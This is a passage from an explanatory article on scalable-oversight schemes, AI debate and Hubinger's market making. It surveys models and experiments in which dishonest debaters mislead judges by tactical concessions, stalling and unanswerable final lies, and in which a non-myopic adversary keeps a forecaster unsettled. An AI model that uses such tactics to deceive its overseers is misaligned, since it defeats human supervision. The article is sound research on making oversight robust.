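He said that what to conclude when two different answers are both defensible for *N* steps is "basically the open research question". He hoped that judges could draw stronger conclusions as *N* grows, building each on the one before. That depends on false answers becoming harder to defend as debates get longer. If every claim has a convincing rebuttal, as the argument from endless rebuttal assumes, a false answer might be just as defensible as the true one at every length.

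Demski asked whether debaters would have any reason to justify their claims, whether their justifications would be honest, and why the judge should trust them when one debater is probably lying. On the first point, Christiano replied that a debater who gives a justification wins if the other neither gives one nor challenges it. In the dispute about the sum, Bob would therefore win with 91, provided Alice had enough time to pick a half and try to prove him wrong. Christiano said that a dishonest justification may succeed at first, but that opponents will eventually learn to challenge it. He left open how much a debater can justify in *N* steps, so his answer to the question about trust is incomplete.

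Demski also worried that debaters who know the length of the debate could make indefensible claims at the end. Christiano replied that a judge with no steps left shouldn't accept "X because Y and Z" unless Y, Z and the inference are all self-evident. Otherwise, "I don't know but I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X". He gave a similar reply about circular arguments too long for the debate to expose, saying that the judge will be very uncertain about the final claim and should be equally uncertain about everything that rests on it.

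This is a good defence against a liar's last statement, but it treats an honest last statement with the same suspicion. An honest debater has to choose claims that fit the time available in order to be believed. Christiano thought good debaters would do this, because judges would mostly ignore any claim if a debater could defend the opposite equally well in the remaining time. The proposal to lower debaters' scores for continuing also favours claims with short arguments, but it relies on the score rather than the judge's scepticism.

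In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski still found it strange that a judge should accept claims about large computations until someone disproves them. He preferred a judge who evaluates each claim on its merits. Christiano expected the two approaches to agree eventually, because if debate works, the better answer wins, and a judge who knows that debate works will honestly believe the winner. He added that the argument that debate works does not rely on this.

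### When conceding is a tactic

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes the rules OpenAI was using for debates between people at the end of 2019. In each round, both debaters make a short argument and then object to parts of the other's. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. If any objections are challenged, the next round is about one of them, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate.

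If the debaters stop with rounds to spare, the judge is instructed to apply a version of Christiano's rule. The judge assumes that a debate about any conceded objection would more likely than not have led the judge to accept it, and that nobody missed an obvious objection the judge would probably have accepted. If the rounds have run out, the judge makes neither assumption.

Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that these assumptions were wrong, because a debater may concede for tactical reasons. Suppose Bob is lying and has a 10% chance of winning. He gains by making any objection with a better chance of success than that, and he finds one with a 20% chance. Alice would win 80% of the time if she challenged it. If she would win 85% of the time after conceding it, she should concede. The judge then assumes that the objection was probably good, although they would have rejected it 80%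 of the time if Alice had challenged it.

The instruction is hard to repair because the right conclusion from a concession depends on why debaters concede, which depends on what the judge will conclude. A judge who draws the wrong conclusion from silence also gives debaters a reason to stay silent when they should answer.

Under the same instructions, the judge assumes that one debater is completely honest. The judge can therefore decide the debate on compelling evidence that a debater has lied, much as in Demski's first-falsehood rule, and any claim that both debaters accept counts as true. Barnes and colleagues argue that this is safe under optimal play as long as the honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. They are less sure about training, where both debaters may be lying and the judge may not reliably reward the one who lies less.

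### Five facts and time for two

In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), the economists Glazer and Rubinstein worked out which judging rule makes the fewest errors when there isn't time to hear everything. The debaters in their model can't lie, so only what goes unsaid can mislead the judge.

In their model, five equally important facts each favour either Alice or Bob, which gives 32 possible combinations. Whoever is favoured by at least three facts should win. Both debaters know all five facts and the judge knows none. Each debater can reveal only facts that favour their own side, and there is time for only two facts in total. The judge decides beforehand which arguments will win, aiming to pick the wrong winner in as few of the 32 combinations as possible.

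Suppose Alice reveals a fact, Bob replies with another, and the judge lets any reply defeat the first fact, as under the high-school rule. Bob then wins unless all five facts favour Alice. She deserves to win in 16 combinations but wins in only one, so the judge makes 15 errors, compared with 16 for a judge who ignored the debate and always chose Bob.

| Who speaks | What wins | Errors out of 32 |
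|---|---|---|
| Alice, then Bob | Any reply from Bob | 15 |
| Alice only | Any two facts | 10 |
| Alice only | Two facts with neighbouring numbers | 5 |
| Both at once | The best possible rule | 5 |
| Alice only | Two facts from 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Alice, then Bob | The best possible rule | 3 |

(When both speak at once, the debaters may have to choose at random, so the 5 is an expected number.)

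The best rule for Alice alone works because any three facts must include two from the first group or both from the second, so she always wins when she should. She also wins wrongly in the four combinations where she has one of those pairs and no other facts.

With both debaters speaking in turn, the judge can get down to three errors by accepting only certain replies.

| Alice's fact | Replies that win for Bob |
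|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Fact 2 answers fact 1 and fact 4 doesn't, even though all five facts are equally important and independent of each other, because the judge also learns from the replies Bob didn't give. Glazer and Rubinstein suppose that Bob gives a winning reply if he has one, and otherwise gives the lowest-numbered fact in his favour. If he answers fact 1 with fact 4, the judge can infer that facts 2 and 3 both favour Alice, so Alice has at least three facts and should win. If he answers with fact 3, there is a 75% chance that she should win, and if he answers with fact 2, only a 20% chance. A judge who only wants to be right therefore has good reason to follow the table.

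Under this rule, the debater who speaks last can still lose. Alice wins if she opens with fact 1 and Bob answers with fact 3, and she also wins if she opens with fact 3 and he answers with fact 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every rule with the minimum number of errors contains a pair like this, where neither fact is a good answer to the other.

People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. Their opponent has just shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and they have time to name only one city where it improved. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. In a debate about which of two television channels was better, 69% of 58 students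 preferred to answer evidence about Tuesday with evidence about Wednesday rather than Thursday. The surveys were small, and Glazer and Rubinstein say establishing the pattern would take more research.

A judge also needs a rule that people can state and remember. For the five cities, an obvious rule is that Bob must answer a city in the Far East with another in the Far East, and a city elsewhere with another elsewhere. With this rule, the judge makes seven errors. A judge who hears only Alice, and requires two cities from the same group, makes four. So adding an opponent can make the verdict less reliable if the judge's rule for replies is too crude.

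Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate with no errors, though it breaks their restriction that debaters can only reveal facts. Alice lists three facts that she says favour her, without proving them. Bob wins if he can show that one of them favours him, and otherwise Alice wins. He can do this only if her list contains a false claim, and one step is always enough to expose it. So if he shows nothing, the judge can accept her list. But this only works if Bob can't fake his evidence, because Alice has no turn left to answer it.

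## How wrong can a debate be when it is cut short?

Glazer and Rubinstein counted how often a judge picks the wrong winner when there is time for only two of five facts. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, ask how far the winning answer can be from the truth in debates of any length. Their debaters can only reveal true facts, and the judge can check any one of them, so the last claim is checkable and premise 5 of the argument from endless rebuttal is false. Even so, if the debate stops one round too early, the winning answer can be as far from the truth as possible.

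### Revealing one feature at a time

In what Kovařík and Carey call a *feature debate*, the world is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for a number that depends on some of the features and also lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The rules are:

1. Both debaters see every feature, and the judge sees none.
2. The debaters state their answers at the same time.
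3. A coin toss decides who speaks first. The debaters then take turns revealing one new feature each for *N* rounds, so the judge sees 2*N* features.
4. The judge uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, to estimate the answer from those features.
5. Each debater scores the distance from its opponent's answer to the judge's estimate, minus the distance from its own.

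If Alice answers 0.9, Bob answers 0.2 and the judge ends up at 0.6, Alice scores 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and Bob scores −0.1. The judge adopts Alice's answer because she has the higher score.

The error is the distance between the adopted answer and the true one. Kovařík and Carey mostly study the worst case, which is the largest error across every world that could occur, however unlikely, and every answer that optimal debaters might give. They also consider the average error.

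### Enough rounds, and one too few

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, *N* rounds are enough. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, and the judge then knows the answer, so neither debater gains by giving a false one. The debate may need all *N* rounds even though the judge sees 2*N* features, because one debater can spend every turn on irrelevant ones.

If the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, a debater who wants to hide the truth can again waste every turn, and this time the other debater runs out of turns with one relevant feature left to reveal. Kovařík and Carey prove that the error can then be 1, the maximum. For some questions it is one half on average. They describe three ways this happens.

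### Unfair questions

Some answers take much longer to prove than to argue against. Suppose a trip is possible only if the passport will arrive in time, the flight has a seat and the hotel has a room. The judge thinks each condition has a 1/2 chance of being true and that the three are independent, so the judge's first estimate of the chance that the trip is possible is 1/8. In fact, all three are true. Alice argues that the trip is possible, and Bob argues that it isn't.

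In a debate of two rounds, Alice reveals that the passport will arrive and that the flight has a seat. Bob reveals the colour of the plane and the name of the hotel manager. The judge's final estimate is one half, because there is still only an even chance of getting the hotel room. Alice needed a turn for each requirement, while Bob only had to avoid helping her. With 12 requirements, she would have left ten open, and the judge's estimate would have been below one in a thousand.

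The estimate can be far too low even when only one requirement is missing. If the judge thinks each requirement has a 1% chance of being true, the estimate is only 1% after Alice has shown two of the three. In Kovařík and Carey's proof, the missing requirement has a probability of zero, so the error is exactly 1.

A judge with accurate expectations would rarely be so wrong, since three requirements with a 1% chance each would all be true on only one trip in a million. But Kovařík and Carey warn that such large errors might become normal if the judge is biased.

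### Unstable debates

The *exclusive-or* of several features, each 0 or 1, is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose three fair coins are hidden under cups, all showing heads, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. The judge's estimate of the probability that it is odd starts at one half and stays there after the judge has seen one coin, and after two, because the last coin is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

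In a debate of two rounds, Alice can reveal only two coins, and Bob reveals none. Both debaters can foresee this, so they both answer "one half". The truth is always 0 or 1, so the error is one half however the coins landed. This debate did no harm, because the judge knew exactly as much at the end as at the beginning. "One half" is also a reasonable way to say that two rounds can't settle the question.

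With different coins, the judge can be confident and wrong. Suppose ten coins each have a 1% chance of landing heads, but all ten have landed heads. Each time a debater reveals a head, the judge assumes that the remaining coins are probably all tails.

| Heads revealed | Judge's estimate that the total is odd |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 6 | 4% |

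The simple rule for rebuttal chains produces the same swings, since the opening claim stands when the number of claims is odd. In a three-round debate about these coins, Alice argues for "odd" and Bob argues for "even", and Bob is right because ten is even. The last speaker always has another head to reveal, and can reveal something irrelevant if the estimate is already favourable. Under optimal play, the judge ends at 93% for "odd" if Alice speaks last and 7% if Bob does.

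Ten heads in a row would come up once in 10^20 tries, so a judge with accurate expectations will almost never see this. A judge who wrongly believes that heads are rare might see it often. The judge in the passport dispute was in a similar position, because the facts about passport offices were ordinary but each one was new to them.

### Stalling

A debater can also use up the opponent's turns by raising a problem that is hard to dismiss. Suppose the trip now depends on whether the flight has a seat. It does, but the judge thinks this is only as likely as not. Three very unlikely problems, such as an airline strike, are also real, and so is an equally unlikely solution to each, such as managers flying the planes. The judge ignores them at first because they are so improbable. But if Bob reveals the strike, the judge's estimate drops almost to zero, and Alice has to use a turn to reveal that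 managers are flying the planes.

If Bob had no problems to raise, Alice would reveal the seat and the judge would know the trip was possible. Instead, Bob raises a problem on each of his two turns. If Alice speaks last, she can answer both, but she has no turn left to mention the seat, so the judge ends at one half. If Bob speaks last, she can't answer his second problem, and the judge ends near zero. Alice can't prevent this by revealing solutions in advance, because there are three problems and she has only two turns.

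Bob needs fewer statements if the problems he raises take Alice more turns to resolve. Kovařík and Carey describe a problem whose solution consists of *k* separate facts, so Alice needs *k* turns to answer one statement from Bob.

### The advantage of speaking last

Kovařík and Carey show that speaking last never hurts in a feature debate. Consider a one-round debate in which Alice wants the judge's estimate to be high and Bob wants it to be low. Alice can usefully reveal feature A or B, and Bob can usefully reveal C or D. The table gives the judge's estimate for each combination.

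| | Bob reveals C | Bob reveals D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reveals A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Alice reveals B | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If Alice speaks first, Bob will choose the lower number in her row. The result would be 0.3 if she revealed A and 0.4 if she revealed B, so she reveals B. This 0.4 is the *max-min*, the highest of the row minimums. If Bob speaks first, Alice will choose the higher number in his column. The result would be 0.8 if he revealed C and 0.6 if he revealed D, so he reveals D. This 0.6 is the *min-max*, the lowest of the column maximums.

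The max-min is never greater than the min-max. For any row and column, the lowest number in the row is no higher than the number where they cross, which is no higher than the highest number in the column. This includes the row and column the debaters choose. Kovařík and Carey apply the same inequality to debates of any length, so the judge's estimate is at least as high when Alice speaks last as when Bob does. The difference between the two estimates is δ, which is 0.2 in this example.

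The optimal answers are all the numbers from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose Alice answers 0.6 and Bob answers 0.4. Whoever speaks last moves the judge to their own answer and gains 0.2, and the other loses 0.2. A coin toss decides the order, so each debater scores zero on average. If Alice answered 0.9 instead, she would lose 0.1 when speaking last and 0.5 when speaking first, an average loss of 0.3. Debaters therefore have a reason to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, but none to prefer the truth within that range.

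The worst error over the optimal answers is always at least δ/2, because the true answer can't be closer than δ/2 to both ends of the range. If the true answer is 0.5, each end is wrong by 0.1, which is δ/2. Any other true answer is further than that from at least one end. The debaters might still happen to choose a better answer than the worst one.

### Swapping the order

This suggests testing a debate by repeating it with the speaking order reversed. Kovařík and Carey say that if the debaters' scores change significantly, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Tossing a coin for the order makes the debate fair to the debaters, but the judge's final estimate still depends on the coin.

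If both debaters give the same answer, they both score zero in either order, which hides any difference between the orders. Assigning them opposite answers and comparing the judge's final estimates is therefore better. The table does this for the examples above, with Alice arguing for "yes" each time.

| Example | Estimate before the debate | Bob speaks last | Alice speaks last | Truth | Gap δ | Worst error |
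|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three requirements, two rounds | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Three fair coins, two rounds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ten biased coins, three rounds | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Stalling, two rounds | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The test detects the error in the biased-coin and stalling examples. It misses the error in the hotel-room and fair-coin examples, because there the judge reaches the same wrong estimate whoever speaks last. A large gap therefore shows that the debate can go wrong, but the judge can still be wrong when the gap is zero. Even when there is a gap, half of it may greatly understate the error, as in the stalling example.

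People may also respond to speaking order for reasons the model doesn't include. Kovařík and Carey note that some real debates may favour the first speaker, who can frame the question or anchor the judge's opinion. An order effect in an experiment could therefore come from these influences or from those in the model.

### Many weak arguments

Order makes no difference if each fact is independent evidence. Suppose the question is whether a used car is reliable, and that if you already knew the answer, one fact about the car wouldn't help you predict the others. Each fact then multiplies the odds that the car is reliable by a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has heard. (Kovařík and Carey add the logarithms of these amounts, which is equivalent.) Each debater does best to reveal the strongest facts for their own side, whatever the other reveals. The max-min and the min-max are therefore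 equal, and there is only one optimal answer.

That answer can still be badly wrong if the debate is short. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Alice has two facts in the car's favour, one that multiplies the odds by 8 and one that multiplies them by 4. Bob has ten facts against it, each of which halves the odds. After two rounds, the odds are 8 × 4 ÷ (2 × 2), or 8 to 1, so the judge is 89% sure that the car is reliable. With all 12 facts, the odds would be 1 to 32, or about a 3% chance that it is reliable. Swapping the order wouldn't reveal the error, because Bob would still have time for only two of his many small points.

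The judge can at least calculate a limit on the error if they know how many facts matter and each debater reveals the strongest ones first. No unrevealed fact can then be stronger than the last one revealed on its side. In this example eight facts are left, and each can change the odds by a factor of at most 4, so the limit for all eight is 4^8, or 65,536. The facts Bob didn't have time for would change the odds by a factor of 256. Kovařík and Carey also use this reasoning to say when a debate can stop early without changing the winner.

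The passport dispute doesn't fit this model, since Bob's remark about expedited service matters only because Alice said the passport would be late.

### When later facts matter less

A short debate can also come close to the truth if we know a limit on how much each feature can change the answer. Suppose the first feature can change it by at most *L*/2, the second by *L*/4, the third by *L*/8, and so on. The cost of a holiday might roughly follow this pattern, with the flight mattering most, then the hotel, then the meals. A small change in a feature must also cause at most a proportionally small change in the answer.

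Kovařík and Carey combine this assumption with smaller arguments that each reveal one binary digit of a feature. The judge learns from the first digit whether the feature is in the upper or lower half of its range, and each later digit halves the remaining range. They compare this to learning which city someone lives in before learning the full address.

A debater can then limit the error without any help from the opponent. The debater reveals a digit of the first feature, then one digit each of the first two features, then one each of the first three, and so on. After *n* of these batches, which take *N* = 1 + 2 + … + *n* rounds, every world that fits the revealed digits has an answer within

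*L*(*n* + 2)/2^(*n* + 1)

of the true one. With *L* = 1, this is 0.5 after three rounds, 0.19 after ten and 0.006 after 55. Since either debater can force the judge's estimate this close to the truth, it ends up there whoever speaks last.

Kovařík and Carey state the bound more simply as *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where the brackets mean that √*N* is rounded down to a whole number. Their proof doesn't quite establish this for some short debates. With six rounds, for example, the simple formula gives 0.25*L*, but the proof gives a weaker bound of 0.31*L*. In either case, the error shrinks quickly as rounds are added.

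The answer here may depend on infinitely many features, so the debaters could make relevant points forever. A long enough finite debate can still come as close to the truth as you like, because later points matter less and less. A finite debate about the coins has no such guarantee, because any one coin can reverse the answer. Kovařík and Carey leave open which real debates resemble the smooth case, and they say the particular weights matter less than the fact that such weights can limit the error.

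### What the model leaves out

The debaters can't lie. Kovařík and Carey justify this by saying that a debater gains nothing by lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test and penalize it. But nobody can point out a lie in the last statement, so the judge would have to save their one check for it, unless a debater had disputed an earlier statement.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses zero-sum debates in which debaters can say anything without penalty. The judge picks the best rule for using the transcript, assuming the debaters will settle into the equilibrium that is worst for the judge. The judge's chance of error is then exactly the same as with no debate. It can't be higher, because the judge could ignore the debaters, and it may not be lower, because the messages may carry no information, as in the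 economic theory of "cheap talk". This is a worst case, so some debates of this kind may still help, but the result shows how much feature debate depends on facts that the judge can trust.

Leaving out high-level claims, by contrast, makes debate look weaker than it might be. Alice can't say "all the requirements are true" and challenge Bob to name one that isn't. If she could, one exchange would settle the question however many requirements there were. She could also deal with stalling by claiming that every problem has a solution and letting Bob pick one problem to dispute. A feature debate about 1,024 fair coins needs 1,024 rounds. If Alice instead had to say whether each half of the coins contained an odd number of heads, Bob could find a false claim with ten challenges, as in the debate about a sum.

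Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to whether debate works. A debater who makes a high-level claim is also committed to it and can lose by contradicting it later. The examples above therefore don't prove that every form of debate would fail on the same questions. But finding a false claim can take many human judgments, even when the debaters may break claims into parts. Li and colleagues prove a minimum number of judgments that any protocol needs to find a flawed part reliably if it treats human judgment as a black box. Their own protocol matches this minimum, so a protocol that needs fewer judgments would have to assume more about how people judge.

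The judge in a feature debate also treats the evidence as if it had arrived by chance, even though the debaters choose what to reveal. As with the unrevealed pixel, a shrewder judge would have learned from Bob's silence that the hotel wasn't full, because if it had been, Bob would have said so and won.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) looks for rules that make use of this kind of selection. In one of its examples, two economists disagree about whether raising the minimum wage increases productivity, and a politician has to decide between them. Each economist can find countries that support their view, so a few examples from each side are weak evidence. But the economist who is right probably has more examples to choose from, and the politician can set up a game to measure this, for instance by naming a region and a decade at random and asking each economist for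 an example from that place and time.

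## Can a debate stop when further arguments no longer change the judge?

A fixed limit on rounds may be one round too few, so a natural alternative is to continue until the judge's belief settles. Irving and colleagues rejected a simple version of this, because a judge may feel sure of Bali only until someone mentions the passport. But a belief can be settled in three senses, and some are much stronger than a feeling of readiness:

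- A belief is *steady* if it hasn't moved lately.
- It is *secure* if no argument that either debater could find would move it.
- It is *final* if no argument at all would move it.

A final belief is always secure, but a more capable debater might change a secure belief by finding an argument that these two can't. Either kind of belief can be false. For example, if a judge refuses to listen, all of the judge's beliefs are final, including any false ones.

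An observer can see only whether the judge's belief is steady. They would need to know every argument the debaters could have made to confirm that it is secure. They would need to know every possible argument to confirm that it is final.

Whether the judge's opinion looks steady depends on when the observer checks it. In the passport dispute, the judge sides with each new statement. If Bob speaks second in each round and the observer checks only at the end of a round, the judge seems to favour Bali throughout. If Alice speaks second, the judge seems to favour Alaska just as firmly. A rule that ended the debate after three identical readings would give the win to whoever spoke second.

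### When the loser can't catch up

A judge can sometimes stop safely while their belief is still changing. Kovařík and Carey give a rule for debates in which each argument is independent evidence, like the facts about the used car. The rule uses *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, to measure belief, so each argument adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Even odds are 0, and odds of 20 to 1 are about 3.0.

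If both debaters give their strongest arguments first, the trailing debater can recover at most the strength of their latest argument multiplied by the number of rounds left.

Suppose Alice is arguing for "yes" and leads by 3.0, with five rounds left, and Bob's last argument was worth 0.4. He can recover at most 5 × 0.4 = 2.0, which would leave Alice ahead by 1.0. The judge might go from 95% sure of "yes" to 73% sure, but wouldn't change sides, so the debate can stop. With eight rounds left, Bob could recover 3.2 and win, so it would have to continue. (If the debaters give less extreme answers than "yes" and "no", the judge measures the lead from the midpoint between them.)

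The rule doesn't test whether the judge's belief is steady. If Alice and Bob have just made equally powerful arguments, the judge's belief is back where it was, but the next argument could be just as powerful. Debaters also have good reason to give their strongest arguments first, because the debate may end before they can use any they save.

The rule guarantees only that stopping early produces the same winner as the full-length debate, and that winner may be wrong. After two rounds about the car, the odds were 8 to 1 that it was reliable, a lead of 2.1, and Bob's last fact was worth 0.7. If the limit were four rounds, he could recover only 1.4 in the two remaining rounds, so the judge could stop and call the car reliable, although the full set of facts points the other way.

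The rule also fails when arguments depend on each other, as in the exclusive-or debate about fair coins, where only the last coin changes the judge's estimate.

### Paying for another round

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let judges end debates themselves but charged them for each extra round. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, argued about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. One debater defended the right answer to a question about the story and the other defended a wrong one. Both could show the judge short quotations, which the website verified. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

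log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. One who continues twice and then gives the correct answer 90% scores about −0.25, but if they give the wrong answer 90%, they score about −3.4.

Judges maximize their expected logarithmic score by reporting what they really believe, and the 0.05 deduction for each round determines when they should stop. Another round is worthwhile if the judge expects it to raise the logarithmic score by more than 0.05 on average. For example, a well-calibrated judge who is 80% sure can expect a logarithmic score of −0.72 by stopping now, so another round is worthwhile if it would raise that expected score above −0.67.

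| Where the next round may leave the judge | Expected logarithm afterwards | Gain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or 85%, equally likely | −0.71 | 0.01 | Stop |
| 60%, or twice as probably 90% | −0.64 | 0.09 | Continue |

A judge who is 99.5% sure should end the debate regardless of what arguments remain, because even a conclusive proof would gain the judge less than 0.05.

Michael and colleagues didn't penalize the debaters for length. A penalty would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose faster, perhaps by making worse arguments.

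Unlike steadiness, which depends only on past arguments, this rule takes future arguments into account. But the judge has to guess the effect of arguments they haven't heard, and considering only the next round may not be enough. In the exclusive-or debate, a judge who considered only the next coin would stop before seeing any coins.

The judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people. When they instead questioned a single expert, who defended the wrong answer half the time, they were right in 74% of 96 sessions. The debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and each round raised the logarithm by about 0.09, which was more than the scoring formula deducted for it. When GPT-4 played both debaters, the judges learned almost nothing from the rounds, yet they let these debates run for 3.8 rounds on average. They would have scored higher by answering 50% at the start and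 ending the debate there.

Judges also stopped too early, which contributed to a third of the wrong verdicts in debates between people. In 25% of those verdicts (only about six debates), the judge stopped after the opening round, before either debater had replied to the other. In another 8% (about two debates), the judge stopped immediately after changing sides, so the argument that had changed their mind went unanswered.

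Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the opening and after the judge changes their mind. This would have let the other side reply in all of those debates. But if the reply changes the judge's mind again, the rule requires another round, and in the passport dispute the judge could never stop.

Overconfidence also makes judges stop too early, because they underestimate how much they would gain from another round. When judges were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. At that accuracy, a judge who reports 95% confidence would gain about 0.58 bits in log score on average from a round that settled the question, twice what they would expect.

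### Forecasting the judge's final view

Those judges had to guess what further argument would do to their beliefs. Evan Hubinger's proposal, *AI safety via market making*, leaves the guessing to an AI forecaster and sets an AI adversary against it. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure is:

1. The forecaster gives the probability that a person will end up answering "yes".
2. The adversary offers the argument that will move this forecast furthest, in either direction.
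3. The forecaster reads the argument and makes a new forecast.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the forecast stops changing.
5. The person reads all the arguments and gives their own probability.

The forecaster is rewarded more the closer each forecast was to the person's final view, and the adversary is rewarded more the further each argument moved the forecast. After training, people discard the adversary and consult the forecaster. For other kinds of question, the forecaster assigns a probability to each answer the person might write.

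The name comes from a comparison with a betting market. Suppose a share costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the person ends up saying "yes". A trader with $60 knows an argument that would raise the chance of "yes" to 90%. They can buy 100 shares and make the argument, and the shares will then be worth $90 on average. If the argument would instead lower the chance to 20%, they can buy 150 shares in "no" at 40 cents each, which will be worth $120 on average after they make it. If the price stays at 60 cents even though traders could profit from such arguments, presumably none of them has one.

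A settled forecast is therefore better evidence than a steady belief. The adversary had a strong incentive to upset the forecast and failed, which suggests that the person's final belief will be secure.

Under this procedure, a bad final argument fails if an answer to it exists, even if nobody has given that answer yet. This is because the forecaster predicts the person's final view, not their next reaction. When the adversary says that expedited service takes only two weeks, a good forecaster expects the person to hear about the postage eventually, so the forecast hardly changes and the adversary gets almost no reward.

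Hubinger thinks this could be more thorough than debate, which compares only the two answers the debaters chose. His adversary can argue for any answer and change sides whenever that helps it. But he claims only that no *single* further argument would move a settled forecast much. Two arguments that work only together might still overturn the forecast if they are too long to fit in one statement.

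### Settled and wrong

Commenters on the proposal pointed out that a person who has stopped changing their mind may still be wrong. Hubinger agreed that some false arguments might convince people more than any true one, even after those people had heard every reply. He hoped to expose lies by letting the adversary question earlier copies of itself and inspect how those copies worked.

An adversary could also settle someone's belief with an opening argument that pushes them to an extreme view and persuades them to read nothing else, as one commenter imagined. The forecast would make one huge jump and never move again, so the adversary would collect a large reward and the procedure would stop. Another commenter gave "Run out of the room!" as an example of such an argument.

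Some beliefs would take far too long to settle. Another commenter gave the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it for more than three centuries and are still confused. If training stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the forecaster would learn to predict whatever the person happened to think at that point, which could be almost random. Hubinger said he would train until the forecast settled. The commenter suggested discarding any question that took too long, but then the forecaster would have no experience of slow questions. Hubinger said he didn't really know how it would handle them, because that depends on how neural networks generalise.

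### What if the adversary can upset every answer?

The forecast might also have no stable point. Suppose the question is the sum of 100 numbers, and the forecaster correctly expects the person to say about 1,000. The adversary says it picked two of the numbers at random, 20 and 30, which suggests a total of 2,500, but it actually picked two of the largest. If this would shift the person's answer even slightly, the adversary gains by saying it, so the forecaster can't settle on the truth. The same could happen with every other answer.

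Hubinger replied that someone could explain to the person why the sample was misleading. If the forecaster expects that explanation, it gains nothing from the trick. The commenter answered that this works only if all the arguments fit into the transcript. In effect, they disagreed about whether rebuttals run out. If they don't, the person never reaches a final view, and the forecaster can only predict the view the person holds when the procedure stops.

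The commenter also thought that market making would need far longer transcripts than debate. In the debate about eight numbers, the judge can skip checking half the list if Bob doesn't dispute it. A person reading the adversary's arguments has no opponent whose silence they can rely on, so they would have to do all seven additions. To fix this, Hubinger proposed letting arguments cite the forecaster's predictions about shorter lists, which led to the worry about circular support.

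In another example, a person has to estimate how many of a large number of coins came up heads. They see only the coins that the adversary reveals, one per round, and count each hidden coin as half a head. Say there are 100 coins, 60 of them heads, and ten rounds. The person's estimate starts at 50, and each revealed coin moves it up or down by a half. If the adversary picks coins at random, the ten will include six heads on average, so the estimate will end at about 6 + 90/2 = 51.

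The forecaster can see all the coins and knows the answer is 60. But its task is to predict the person's answer, so it forecasts 51. It can't tell which coins are coming next, so each one moves the forecast and earns the adversary a reward. The forecast never settles and isn't close to the truth.

Hubinger's case is stronger when there is time to reveal every coin. The forecaster then knows where the person will end up, so it should say 60 from the beginning. The commenter objected that the adversary would earn nothing this way and could do better by randomly revealing a coin in some rounds and staying silent in others. The forecaster could then never be sure how much the person would learn, so its forecasts would keep moving.

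Hubinger answered that the adversary has to be *myopic*, meaning that it must choose each argument only for the reward that argument brings, taking the forecaster as it is. An adversary that stayed silent to keep the forecaster uncertain would not be myopic. The commenter asked how anyone could train a myopic adversary, since a less predictable adversary earns more in every round. Hubinger suggested a training method that doesn't encourage longer-term strategies and tools for inspecting the adversary, but said it was "still pretty unknown" whether this would work.

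Market making needs myopia for a second reason. The researcher Katja Grace had earlier proposed paying a liar whenever their information changed your mind. Paul Christiano concluded that her scheme was unworkable, because the liar would earn the most by splitting the information into tiny pieces. A far-sighted adversary could do the same, so a procedure that stops when the forecast moves only slightly might stop before the adversary has revealed most of the information. The stopping rule is therefore reliable only if training makes the adversary myopic, and nobody had demonstrated such training when Hubinger proposed the rule.

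### Settled to within 0.2

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried market making with existing language models. One model played both forecaster and trader. As forecaster, it made a claim, explained its reasoning and gave a probability. As trader, it argued for the largest possible change in that probability. The exchange ended when the highest and lowest of the last three probabilities differed by no more than 0.2, or after ten judgments.

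They compared the forecaster's last judgment with its first on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Models from the Qwen3 family gained between 6 and 10 percentage points in accuracy on average, depending on the set. The GPT and Llama families gained less, and each lost about a point on questions about justice. OpenAI's two open-weight models became less accurate on four of the five sets. Some of the gains may have come from giving a model longer to think, since the comparison is with its first answer.

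This stopping rule measures only how steady the forecasts are. Forecasts of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.64 would count as settled, although they rise each time and have already crossed from "no" to "yes". The forecaster also reports its own current opinion, whereas in Hubinger's design it predicts what a person will think after hearing everything. If the trader fails to change that opinion, it may only be because the model can't detect the flaws in its own reasoning.

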